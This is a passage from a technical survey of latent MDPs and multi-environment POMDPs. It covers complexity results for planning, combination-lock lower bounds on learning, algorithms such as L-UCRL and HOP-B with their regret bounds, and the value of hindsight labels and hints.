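Steimle proves that finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard, and credits Le Tallec with the first proof. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that some of these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

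Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing truth values for variables x₁, x₂, … so that every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", is true. Each clause becomes an environment. The agent goes through the variables in order and chooses true or false for each. If a choice makes the environment's clause true, the episode ends with no penalty. If none does, the agent receives a penalty of 1 after the last variable. A policy's average penalty is zero exactly when its choices make every clause true, so a fast method for finding the best policy would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

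Memory doesn't help in this construction, because the agent reaches each variable by the same route in every environment. The difficulty is finding one sequence of choices that suits many environments.

The construction needs one environment per clause. When the number of environments M is small and fixed, point-based value iteration, which rounds beliefs to a grid, finds nearly optimal policies in polynomial time. If the grid spacing is d and the reward at each step is at most 1, each rounding changes a plan's average reward by at most dH, so H roundings give an error of at most dH². Kwon and colleagues give a running time of order HSA × (1/d)^O(M). With a spacing of 0.001, the grid has 1,001 points for two environments, about 500,000 for three and about 42 billion for five.

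Practical solvers avoid most of the grid by considering only beliefs that the agent might reach. Heuristic search value iteration, which *Multi-Environment POMDPs* adapts to several environments, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value. Starting from the initial belief, it repeatedly follows the most promising action and then the observation after which the bounds are furthest apart, tightening both bounds along the way. It stops when the bounds at the initial belief are close enough. Belief updates are also fast, taking time proportional to M rather than the S² of a general POMDP with S states, according to *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026).

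### Giving up memory

The earlier guarantee for memoryless policies, at least 1/M of the hidden-context optimum when rewards are never negative, is the best possible. With H pulls of the always-or-never levers, the best memoryless policy earns H/2 and the hidden-context optimum is H − 1/2. The ratio is

(H/2) / (H − 1/2) = H / (2H − 1),

which is 0.526 for ten pulls, 0.503 for a hundred, and approaches 1/2. The same happens with M levers of which exactly one pays in each environment. A memoryless policy earns H/M. An agent with memory tries the levers in turn and wastes (M − 1)/2 pulls on average, so the ratio approaches 1/M.

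Memoryless policies are still attractive when people have to carry them out. A doctor can follow a guideline that depends only on the patient's current condition, without calculating a belief over the possible environments.

The standard exact method is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable xₜ(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. A second set of variables, vₘ,ₜ(s), holds the value of the policy in each environment. The program maximises the weighted average of the starting values, subject to

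vₘ,ₜ(s) ≤ Rₘ(s, a) + Σₛ′ Tₘ(s′ | s, a) vₘ,ₜ₊₁(s′) + B(1 − xₜ(s, a)),

where Rₘ(s, a) is the average immediate reward and B is a large number. For the chosen action, the last term vanishes and the constraint limits the value to what that action really earns. For all other actions, B is so large that the constraint has no effect. The x variables carry no index m, which forces the policy to be the same in every environment.

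Su and Petrik point out that these programs scale poorly. Steimle had more success with a branch-and-bound method, which starts with a separate policy for each environment and then adds requirements that the policies agree in particular states at particular steps. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) treats problems with an unlimited horizon, where finding the best policy is also NP-hard. Su and Petrik instead adjust a randomised policy along the gradient of its average reward. Each adjustment improves the policy, but the result may be only a local maximum.

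A much faster heuristic works backwards and picks, in each state, the action with the highest weighted average value across environments. It always uses the original weights, which is a mistake when the state is evidence about which environment the agent is in. If only environment 2 leads to a state, an agent there should ignore environment 1. In Steimle's random tests, the heuristic came within 1% of the best memoryless policy every time. Averaging all the environments into a single MDP and solving that did worse, losing 3.5% on average and up to 51.9%.

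In the same tests, memory made almost no difference. Over 120 small random problems, the best memoryless policy's reward fell short of the best history-dependent one's by less than 0.1% on average, and never by more than 2%. Memory nearly doubles the reward in the lever example, but the random problems had at most five decisions and the same rewards in every environment, so the agent had little time to learn and little use for what it learned.

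### Infer the environment, then commit

Chen and colleagues give a planning method that uses memory only at the start of the episode. It applies when the environments behave differently enough for the agent to identify the context from its first W steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. It solves each of the M environments as an ordinary MDP.
2. For every possible history of the first W steps, it finds the most likely environment.
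3. It works backwards over these histories to choose the early actions, knowing that from step W the agent will follow the optimal policy of the most likely environment.

After step W, the agent ignores further evidence. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the agent commits to the wrong environment with probability at most ε, these errors reduce its average total reward by at most ε.

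There are about (SA)^W histories to consider, so the running time is (SA)^W times a polynomial in S, A, H and M. If every pair of environments is at least δ apart for every state and action, it is enough to take

W = 2 log(M/ε) / δ².

For δ = 0.5, M = 2 and ε = 0.05, W is about 30 steps. Even with two states and two actions, that means around 10¹⁸ histories, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest. The lever example is much easier, because the agent only has to remember which environment the evidence favors and by how much. The method's advantage is that W grows slowly with the number of environments. Going from 2 environments to 200 raises W from about 30 to about 66, while a belief grid goes from one dimension to 199.

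Chen and colleagues also show that a much faster general method is unlikely. Even for environments that are δ apart everywhere, an algorithm polynomial in M, S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ would imply P = NP. A sharper bound follows from the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. Under this hypothesis, no planner can run in time

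A^o(log(1/ε)/δ²),

and a similar bound holds for the dependence on M, with log M / log log M in place of log(1/ε). The exponent in their own method is therefore close to the best possible. A longer episode doesn't make planning any faster, although it does make learning easier.

### When one policy must work in every environment

Researchers in formal verification want to guarantee that a controller meets a specification, so they usually judge a policy by how it performs in its worst environment rather than on average. The specification often applies to an infinite run, for example requiring that the controller eventually reach a target or answer every request.

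*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two levels of guarantee with a deck of cards. Someone has removed one card from a full deck. The agent may look at a random card and put it back as often as it likes, and then must name the missing card. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, it wins with probability 1. Suppose instead that someone has added a duplicate of one card, and the agent must name that card. By looking many times and naming the card it has seen most often, the agent can bring its chance of winning as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1, because any sample may be misleading.

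When an agent must succeed with probability 1, averaging over the environments and considering the worst case lead to the same answer. If every environment has positive weight, a policy with an average success probability of 1 must succeed with probability 1 in each of them.

When values are below 1, the worst-case and average goals differ. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves that the best worst-case value equals the lowest hidden-context optimum over all possible weights on the environments. For a single pull of the 0.75/0.25 levers, the hidden-context optimum is lowest at equal weights, where it is 0.5. Choosing a lever by coin flip guarantees the same value in both environments. The worst-case value can therefore be found by running a planner for the average objective on a fine grid of weights.

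The policies may still differ, since a deterministic policy is always enough to optimise the average but optimising the worst case may require randomising. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* shows that with n environments and a fixed horizon, the agent never needs to randomise over more than n deterministic policies. The best mixture may leave out the policies that are best in each environment. In the paper's example, mixing the best action for each environment guarantees 0.5, while mixing two actions that are best in neither guarantees 0.75.

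### Which problems become easier than in a general POMDP

| Problem | Hidden environment, visible state | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward over a fixed horizon | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach a target with probability 1 | PSPACE-complete, polynomial time for fixed M | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 | PSPACE-complete, polynomial time for fixed M | No algorithm exists |
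| Approximate the best probability of reaching a target | Algorithms exist | No algorithm exists |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time.

The gains are all in problems about unlimited runs, whereas most work on latent MDPs assumes a fixed horizon.

The results for probability 1 and close to 1 extend from reaching a target to parity objectives, a general format for specifications of endless runs. Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges proved the probability-1 result for the broader class of Rabin objectives in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*. Chatterjee and colleagues needed doubly exponential memory to approximate the best probability. Bordais and Raskin reduced this to exponential memory, and to polynomial memory if the probabilities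 are written in unary, so that the input's length grows with the numbers themselves. Raskin notes that nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide exactly if the best probability is at least a given threshold, even when the objective is just to reach a target.

The approximation algorithm works because the context never changes. An observation that is equally likely in all environments leaves the belief unchanged, but after enough observations that distinguish them, the belief in at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. The planner can drop that environment with little loss and repeat the process until only an ordinary MDP is left. In a general POMDP, dropping a state this way could cause a large loss, because the hidden state might later change to the one that was dropped.

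Bordais and Raskin also show that a POMDP shares this property exactly when an agent that knows the hidden state for certain will always know it from then on. An algorithm can convert any such POMDP into a set of environments with a hidden context, though the result may be exponentially larger.

### When the state is partly hidden too

Most of these advantages disappear if the agent can't see the state either. A multi-environment POMDP with one environment is an ordinary POMDP, so any problem that is undecidable for POMDPs is undecidable here too. But over a fixed horizon, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* proves that finding the best worst-case value is PSPACE-complete, the same as with a single environment.

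For simpler kinds of POMDP, adding environments can make planning harder. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, compare several kinds over a fixed horizon. Planning without observations is NP-complete, and it stays NP-complete with several environments because the context becomes part of the hidden state and the combined model still has no observations. A mixture of MDPs, by contrast, is not itself an MDP, and planning goes from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete. Planning is also NP-complete when the agent sees the true state only at random moments, with known probabilities, but it becomes PSPACE-complete when the agent is unsure of those probabilities.

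Restricting the agent to memoryless policies simplifies planning less for the worst case than for the average. For the average, a planner needs to consider only deterministic policies and can evaluate each one quickly. For the worst case, the best memoryless policy may have to randomise, and the planner must then find probabilities that satisfy a system of polynomial inequalities. Bovy and colleagues prove that, even when the agent sees the state, finding such a policy is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of such inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a problem whose difficulty lies somewhere between NP and PSPACE.

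## Why can learning take exponentially many episodes?

An agent that doesn't already know the set of environments has to learn it by acting, and Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can be extremely slow. In some latent MDPs, finding a policy within ε of the hidden-context optimum takes at least on the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. With 5 environments, 50 states and 10 actions, (SA/M)^M is 100⁵, or ten billion. Later papers often quote the bound as (SA)^M, which differs only by a factor that depends on M. Because the bound counts episodes, faster computers and better planners don't help.

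### A combination lock with three environments

The proof constructs a latent MDP that works like a combination lock. In the version with three equally likely environments, an episode has three steps. There is one state for each step, plus a sink, which the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing. Each step has one right action, and the three right actions together form the code. The code is the same in every environment, but the environments react to it differently:

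| Environment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right action continues, all others lead to the sink | Right action continues, all others lead to the sink | Right action pays 1 |
| 2 | Every action continues | Right action leads to the sink, all others continue | Nothing pays |
| 3 | Right action leads to the sink, all others continue | Right action continues, all others lead to the sink | Nothing pays |

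If environment 1 were the only one, the code would be easy to find. A wrong action would lead immediately to the sink, so with ten actions the agent would need at most ten tries per step. Environments 2 and 3 never give any reward, but they hide this feedback. On the first step, a wrong action leads to the sink in environment 1 and the right action leads to the sink in environment 3, so the agent reaches the sink equally often whichever action it takes.

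The same thing happens on the second step:

| First two actions | Environments that avoid the sink on step 1 | Environments that also avoid it on step 2 | Can the third action pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes, if it is right |
| Right, wrong | 1 and 2 | 2 | No |
| Wrong, right | 2 and 3 | 3 | No |
| Wrong, wrong | 2 and 3 | 2 | No |

Whatever the agent does, it has a 2/3 chance of still being outside the sink after one step and a 1/3 chance after two. All wrong sequences therefore look the same, even those with two of the three actions right, so the agent learns only that the sequence it tried is wrong.

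With ten actions there are 10³ = 1,000 sequences to search, and the right one earns a reward only in environment 1, which is drawn a third of the time. The agent learns nothing about the code from an episode that ends in the sink. If it has taken two right actions and has not reached the sink, it must be in environment 1, and the third action shows whether the sequence is the code. The agent can therefore test one sequence every three episodes on average. It has to test about 500 sequences to find the code, which takes about 1,500 episodes.

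The learner earns no reward while it searches for the code, whereas entering the code would earn an average of 1/3 per episode, so its learning regret is about 500. An agent that knows the code enters it in every episode. Telling this agent which environment it is in would not help, because environments 2 and 3 never give a reward. The entire loss therefore comes from having to learn the code, and none of it from the hidden context.

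Each additional environment can hide the feedback from one more step. With M environments, the probability that the agent is not in the sink after t steps is (M − t)/M for t up to M − 1, regardless of its actions. With ten actions to choose from at each step, there are 100,000 possible codes for five environments and ten billion for ten environments.

### How states and noise enter the bound

So far the number of codes is A^M. To raise the base from A to about SA/M, Kwon and colleagues replace each step of the lock with a small tree of states. The agent moves down the tree, and only its complete path counts as right or wrong. For example, a tree with two actions and three levels has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 states and 2³ = 8 paths. Three such trees and a sink use 22 states and give 8³ = 512 codes, compared with 2³ = 8 for the plain lock. In general, each of the M trees can have about S/M states and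 therefore on the order of SA/M paths.

The factor 1/ε² comes from noisy rewards. Suppose the last step gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except that the right code in environment 1 raises that probability slightly. Detecting a difference of ε between any two policies' average rewards takes on the order of 1/ε² tries, and the agent needs that many for every code. If the difference is 0.1, it needs on the order of 100 tries for each of the 1,000 codes.

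### Exponential in environments, not in episode length

The bound is for the worst case, so typical latent MDPs may be easier to learn. It also doesn't imply that learning time grows exponentially with episode length. For deterministic environments, where an action always has the same result in the same state of the same environment, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about H(SA)^M episodes, up to factors that depend on M.

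The algorithm relies on a simple observation. If an agent repeats the same actions in several episodes and sees different results, the environments must differ at that point, and each result rules out at least one of them. The algorithm works forward through the episode and keeps a list of situations, each consisting of a state and the revealing results seen on the way there. For every situation and every action, it does the following:

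1. It replays a known sequence of actions that leads to the situation in at least one environment, then takes the new action. It repeats this for on the order of M log M episodes, which is enough to see every possible result if the environments are equally likely.
2. If the result is always the same, the action reveals nothing new. The algorithm records the next state and keeps the list of revealing results unchanged.
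3. If the results differ, it adds each one to a separate copy of the list, which creates several new situations.

At the end, the situations and the recorded probabilities form one large ordinary MDP, which a standard planner can solve.

The number of situations stays limited because M − 1 revealing results are enough to leave a single environment. There are at most MSA different results to choose from, one for each combination of environment, state and action. The total number of episodes is therefore on the order of

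HSA × C(MSA, M − 1) × M log M,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 environments, 4 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this comes to about 440,000, up to a constant factor. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences.

In the three-environment lock, every action on the first two steps is revealing, since it leads to the sink in some environments and not in others. Histories with different actions therefore never merge, and the algorithm has to examine all 10 × 10 × 10 combinations. In a longer episode, this branching would stop once only one environment was still possible.

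General POMDPs have no such limit. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that learning can take on the order of A^H/ε² episodes even with deterministic transitions and only 2H states. Two hidden states per step are enough to create this difficulty. One means that every action so far was right, and the other means that at least one was wrong. If both produce the same observations, the agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares the early actions to the dials of a combination lock and the whole problem to a bandit with A^(H−1) arms.

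The hidden part of a latent MDP never changes within an episode, so it can't record the agent's mistakes. Mistakes show up in the visible state, and the lock needs another environment to disguise each one. With 3 environments (M), 20 states (S), 10 actions (A) and 20 steps (H), (SA)^M is 8 million, while A^H is 10²⁰. Kwon and colleagues showed in 2024 that learning in general latent MDPs, including those with random transitions, also avoids exponential dependence on H when M is fixed.

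### Environments that differ only in their rewards

The first lock depends on environments that send the agent to different states. An obvious way to make learning easier would be to require that all environments share the same transitions and differ only in their rewards. The agent could then learn its way around once and use this knowledge in every episode. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, proved that even this can take

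(SA)^Ω(√M) / ε²

episodes, where Ω(√M) means at least a constant times √M. The bound holds when ε is smaller than M^(−C√M) for some constant C.

Their lock hides the code in the correlations between rewards. A small example with four equally likely environments shows how this works. The agent passes through the same three states whatever it does. Wrong actions pay 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip in every environment. The right actions pay as follows:

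| Environment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each right action pays in two of the four environments, so on average it looks like a coin flip. Any two right actions produce the results 11, 10, 01 and 00 equally often, as two independent coin flips would. The agent can detect a pattern only by taking all three right actions in the same episode, when the number of wins is always odd. With ten actions there are again 1,000 codes, and every wrong one produces the same distribution of results as three coin flips.

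An agent that knows the code takes the first two right actions. If both win or both lose, the third right action is certain to win. Otherwise the third right action is certain to lose, so the agent picks a wrong action instead, which wins half the time. This earns 1.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for an agent that doesn't know the code.

Sharing the transitions doesn't help because the agent already knows how to reach every state. It doesn't know how the rewards of different actions depend on each other, and it sees only the reward of the action it takes. If it could see the rewards of all ten actions at every step, each episode would test all 1,000 codes at once. A wrong code gives an even number of wins half the time, so after 20 episodes the agent would almost certainly have ruled out every code but the right one. Kwon and colleagues point out that, in general, a number of episodes polynomial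 in M is enough with this fuller feedback.

Extending the pattern to a code of length d takes 2^(d−1) environments, so M environments can hide a code of length 1 + log₂ M. While studying how to learn a mixture of sources from samples, Chen and Moitra (2018), in *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm*, found reward probabilities that hide a much longer code, of length proportional to √M. They left open whether an even longer code is possible. Kwon and colleagues used Chen and Moitra's probabilities for their lower bound. The exponent in their algorithm is at most 2M − 1, which leaves a large gap between the upper and lower bounds.

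The longer code is a less useful hard example because the correlation that reveals it is extremely weak. With 100 environments and C = 1, the lower bound would apply only when ε is below 10⁻²⁰, a level of accuracy nobody needs. The simpler pattern hides a shorter code, but an agent that fails to find that code loses 0.25 per episode, regardless of the code's length.

With only one state, the number of actions matters much less. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) gives an algorithm for latent bandits whose sample complexity is the sum of a term polynomial in A and a term that doesn't depend on A but can be exponential in M. The paper conjectures that some exponential dependence on M is unavoidable but does not prove a lower bound.

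### How closely do real tasks resemble a lock?

Few real tasks hide their feedback this thoroughly. In the first lock, every right action must be exactly as likely to lead to the sink as a wrong one, and even a modest imbalance can reveal the code. Suppose there are ten environments, and environment 1 has probability 0.19 while the others have 0.09 each. On the first step, the agent avoids the sink with probability 0.91 if its action is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A few hundred tries of each action are enough to detect the difference. The same gap appears on the later steps, so the agent can find the code one action at a time, in tens of thousands of episodes instead of billions. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.1, this method would need about 10,000 times as many episodes.

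Most tasks also give some credit for a partly correct attempt. If a tutoring system chooses two good exercises out of three, the student will usually improve somewhat. The reward-only lock would require several types of student whose reactions cancel so precisely that no exercise or pair of exercises has a visible effect on average.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) shows that, in a collection of 155 ordinary deterministic MDPs, the exponential worst case is a poor guide to how well a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm performs. One reason is that the action with the highest value when the agent acts randomly afterwards is often also the best action when it acts optimally afterwards. When this holds, an agent can learn a lot from random play.

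Random play is almost useless in the first lock, because an agent that continues at random wins once in 300 episodes after a right first action and never after a wrong one. In the reward-only lock, random play gives an average total reward of 1.5 after every first action, so average rewards alone don't show which first action is right. However, the 155 MDPs had no hidden context, so they don't show how often latent MDPs behave like locks.

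Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call the hard POMDPs "pathological" because their observations contain no useful information about the hidden state. They prove that polynomially many episodes are enough for a large class of POMDPs whose observations carry such information. But they note that some latent MDPs fall outside this class, so the result doesn't rule out a lock in a particular latent MDP.

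In 2021, Kwon and colleagues ran experiments on randomly generated latent MDPs, which are much less like locks. With three environments, seven states and two actions, their method could recover the environments from statistics on single steps, whereas a lock may require looking at M steps together. The method still needed a million short episodes for its first stage, and it failed when the environments were less than about 0.1 apart in total variation distance.

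The locks also do not cover environments that are easy to tell apart. In the first lock, most environments behave identically on most steps, so the agent learns little from each episode. Clear differences between environments make learning easier if episodes are long enough, but Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues showed that hard cases remain when episodes are too short.

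## How much does it help to be told the environment afterwards, or to get a hint beforehand?

The combination locks are hard to learn only because the agent never finds out which environment it was in. In many tasks it does find out, but too late to use the answer in that episode. A doctor may treat a patient for weeks before a laboratory confirms the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a maze where the context is the goal's location.

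If the agent is told the context at the end of every episode, it can work out the lock's code one step at a time. For example, if the first action led to the sink, that action was wrong if the episode was in environment 1 and right if it was in environment 3. With three environments and ten actions, the agent finds the code in about 30 episodes on average, instead of about 1,500.

With disclosure, the agent also no longer needs to rely on correlations within an episode. Even if each episode lasts a single pull, it can average each lever's payoffs separately for each environment.

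None of this raises the hidden-context optimum, because the agent still has to act before it is told. Only the learning regret falls.

### Optimism when value depends on beliefs

An agent that has rarely tried an action has to decide whether to try it again. Many algorithms use optimism, meaning that the agent assumes each action is as good as the data allow. If the assumption is right, the agent earns a high reward. If it is wrong, the low rewards reduce the agent's estimate of that action, and the agent switches to another.

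In an ordinary MDP, the usual way to explore is to add a bonus to the reward of each state-action pair and shrink the bonus as visits accumulate. A planner working backwards from the last step passes these bonuses on to earlier states, so the agent heads for states it has rarely visited.

This method assigns a value to each state. In a latent MDP, the value also depends on the agent's belief about which environment it is in, and the agent calculates that belief from the same uncertain estimates. An error in the estimated transitions of environment 2 distorts both the reward the agent expects there and the probability it assigns to being there. Raising the value of every state at a given belief is therefore not enough, because the same history leads to different beliefs in the estimated model and the true one.

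Kwon and colleagues (2021) get around this by using alpha vectors, which list what a fixed plan earns in each environment and can be calculated without a belief. If the bonuses raise every entry to at least its true value, the plan's average over the starting weights is also at least its true value. The planner then never underestimates a policy's value, even if the beliefs it calculates along the way are wrong.

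The bonuses have to be hidden rewards, meaning that they count towards a plan's value but the agent in the model never observes them. They differ between environments, so an agent that could see them would learn which environment it was in, and the planner would produce a policy that relies on evidence that doesn't exist in reality.

### L-UCRL step by step

Kwon and colleagues call their algorithm latent upper confidence reinforcement learning, or L-UCRL. It repeats the following steps in every episode:

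1. **Count.** For each environment m, the algorithm keeps the number of times Nₘ(s, a) that the agent has taken action a in state s there, and how often each next state and reward followed. These frequencies are its estimates.
2. **Bound the errors.** The algorithm places a confidence set around the estimates. For transitions, it allows the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities to add up to at most √(c_T / Nₘ(s, a)). The rewards have a similar limit with a constant c_R, and so do the starting states. The constants are large enough that the true latent MDP very probably stays inside the set in all K episodes.
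3. **Add hidden bonuses.** Each state-action pair in environment m receives an extra reward of H × min(1, √(5(c_R + c_T) / Nₘ(s, a))). The factor H is there because a wrong transition can affect the reward of the whole remaining episode. A smaller bonus covers errors in the starting distribution.
4. **Plan.** A planning oracle receives the estimated latent MDP with its bonuses and returns a policy.
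5. **Act and update.** The agent follows this policy for one episode, learns the context, and updates the counts for that environment only.

A purely optimistic algorithm would search the whole confidence set for the model and policy with the highest value, which is harder than planning. The bonuses replace this search with one planning call per episode, which standard methods such as point-based value iteration can handle without modification.

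When the planner evaluates an action, it averages the action's bonuses across environments, weighted by the current belief. If that belief says the agent is probably in environment 2, the agent therefore tends to favor actions it has seldom tried there, even if it has tried them thousands of times in environment 1.

Kwon and colleagues tested L-UCRL on random latent MDPs with 7 environments, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps. It converged to the optimal policy when it was given the environment's identity afterwards. A version that had to infer the environment did as well only when it started from a good model.

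### Where the regret bound comes from

Kwon and colleagues prove that L-UCRL's learning regret is at most of order

HS√(MAN), with N = HK,

up to logarithmic factors. N is the total number of actions the agent takes.

The proof relies on the planner never underestimating a policy's value. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which the planner overestimates the value of the chosen policy, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses the agent collects. The constant c_T is of order S, so the n-th visit to a state-action pair in a given environment adds about H√S/√n to this sum. Over the first N visits, the sum of 1/√n is about 2√N.

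There are MSA combinations of environment, state and action, and they share HK visits. The total is largest when they share them equally, which gives

MSA × 2√(HK/(MSA)) = 2√(MSA × HK).

Multiplying by H√S gives the bound, apart from the factor 2.

### Variance instead of episode length

Zhou and colleagues improve the bound to

√(Var* M Γ S A K) + MS²A,

again up to logarithmic factors. Γ is the largest number of different next states that any action can lead to from any state within one environment. In a maze where the agent can only move up, down, left or right, Γ is at most 4, however large the maze.

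Var* measures how much luck affects the total reward of an episode. It is the largest variance of that total under any deterministic policy in the class considered, including the variation from the draw of the environment. Var* is zero if the latent MDP amounts to a single deterministic MDP, and the regret is then constant apart from logarithmic factors. But Var* can be large even if every environment is deterministic. With the always-or-never levers, an agent that always pulls left earns everything or nothing with equal probability. If the maximum total is 1, this gives a variance of 0.25, the highest possible.

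The two papers scale rewards differently. Kwon and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total for an episode can reach H. Zhou and colleagues limit the total for an episode to 1, which the agent may receive all at once, for example on reaching the goal of a maze. On this second scale, the earlier bound becomes √(MS²AHK). In the new leading term, Γ replaces one factor of S and Var* replaces H.

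Episode length drops out of the bound because uncertainty can't be large at every step. The variance of the total reward is the variance due to the environment and starting state, plus the average sum of the variances added by each transition. If the total reward is at most 1, this sum is at most 0.25, however long the episode is. L-UCRL sets its bonuses to cover the worst possible error at each step, while Zhou and colleagues make each bonus depend on the estimated variance of what follows.

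Suppose there are 5 environments, 50 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, with Γ = 2 and Var* = 0.25. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rescaled bound for L-UCRL is about 1,118√K, and the newer one is about 35√K + 125,000. After 100 million episodes, the bounds are about 0.11 and 0.005 per episode. Because of its second term, the newer bound is worse for the first 125,000 episodes than the trivial bound, under which the agent loses everything.

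The improvement also requires more computation. The new bonuses depend on the policy the planner is evaluating, so an ordinary planner isn't enough, and the paper uses exhaustive search to show that a solution exists. An alternative version of the algorithm searches a confidence set for the most favourable transitions. However, both versions replan only when the number of visits to some state-action pair in some environment has doubled, which in the example means at most about 61,000 planning calls in the first million episodes.

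### What each extra environment costs

Zhou and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, there is a latent MDP on which its regret is at least of order

√(Var* M S A K).

The theorem requires at least six states, at least two actions, at most ⌊S/2⌋! environments, and a number of episodes of order M² + MSA or more. Under these conditions, the upper bound is optimal up to a factor of √Γ and logarithmic factors.

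In the hard example, the agent first passes through a series of states whose order depends on the environment, whatever it does. This tells it the context. It then plays a guessing game with on the order of SA options, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The better option may be different in each environment, so the agent has M separate games to learn and about K/M episodes for each. An ordinary MDP has a regret of order √(SAK), so the total is of order

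M × √(SA × K/M) = √(MSAK).

Hiding the context does not hurt the agent here, because it knows the environment before it has to make any decision that matters. The factor √M comes entirely from having to learn M environments instead of one.

If the learner is told the environment afterwards, going from M = 5 environments to 10 multiplies the leading term of the regret by 1.41. If it is not told, the same change raises the exponential factor (SA/M)^M in the worst case from 10¹⁰ to about 10¹⁷, for S = 50 states and A = 10 actions.

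All these guarantees assume a correct label after every episode. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only when treatment fails, the labelled episodes over-represent failures. The estimates for each disease then understate how well treatment works, and more data of the same kind won't correct them.

### When the whole hidden state comes to light

*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) extends disclosure to general POMDPs, in which the hidden state can change at every step. After each training episode, the learner sees the full sequence of hidden states. For example, a robot that will be deployed with only a cheap camera can train in a laboratory with motion capture. In a data centre, a job's running time is unknown when the scheduler assigns it to a server but known once the job has finished.

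Their algorithm, HOP-B, resembles L-UCRL but needs two kinds of bonus. One covers uncertainty about where an action leads from a hidden state. The other covers uncertainty about which observations a hidden state produces, since even an agent that knew all the transitions would have to visit each hidden state to find this out. With X hidden states and Y possible observations, HOP-B finds a policy within ε of the optimum after about

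(XYH⁵ + XAH⁴) / ε²

episodes. For 20 steps, H⁵ is 3.2 million, which is hardly small, but with ten actions it is far less than the factor of A^H in the worst case without disclosure. In a latent MDP, X is SM and Y is S, so both terms grow in proportion to M.

The result holds even when observations reveal little about the hidden state. Most other guarantees for POMDPs get worse as observations become less informative, so they exclude many tasks, such as controlling a robot by camera when objects block its view.

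Lee and colleagues also prove that some problems need on the order of XY/ε² episodes. In their hard example, the right action depends on which of two hidden states the agent is in, and each observation is only slightly more likely in one than in the other. The agent has to learn which state makes each observation more likely.

In this example, the agent would gain nothing from seeing the hidden state during the training episode instead of afterwards. The final policy must work from observations alone, so the agent has to learn what they mean either way. In the worst case, then, a simulator that shows the true state throughout training is no better than one that reveals it afterwards.

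For problems too large for tables of counts, a second algorithm, HOP-V, chooses among candidate models. Its sample complexity grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the number of states or observations. But it assumes that the candidates include the true model and that a limited number of features can describe the hidden transitions.

### A weak hint before the first step

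Sometimes the information comes early but is unreliable, like a triage nurse's first impression of a patient. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that receives a single hint before each episode. The probability of each hint depends on the environment.

A number α measures the strength of the hint. For any two beliefs about the environment, the total variation distance between the distributions of hints they predict must be at least α times the distance between the beliefs. If α = 1, the hint identifies the environment. With two environments, α is 0.5 if the hint names the right one with probability 0.75, and 0.1 if that probability is 0.55.

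The condition covers mixtures of environments as well as single ones. Suppose a hint can be "high" or "low", and "high" has probability 0.9 in environment 1, 0.5 in environment 2 and 0.1 in environment 3. The hint helps distinguish any two of these environments, but α is zero because environment 2 produces each hint with the same probability as an equal mixture of environments 1 and 3.

A hint also raises the reward that a good policy can earn. The table gives the best average reward over ten pulls of the always-or-never levers when the hint is right with probability 0.75:

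| Version | Ignoring the hint | Using the hint | Knowing the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both levers keep working | 9.5 | 9.75 | 10 |
| The first pull disables the other lever | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Kwon and colleagues therefore consider two benchmarks, the best policy that ignores the hint and the best policy that uses it.

### Keeping every model that fits

The first benchmark is within reach of a general method called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, or OMLE. A basic version appeared in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, and Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*, extended it to a much wider range of problems. It starts with a list of all candidate models and repeats three steps:

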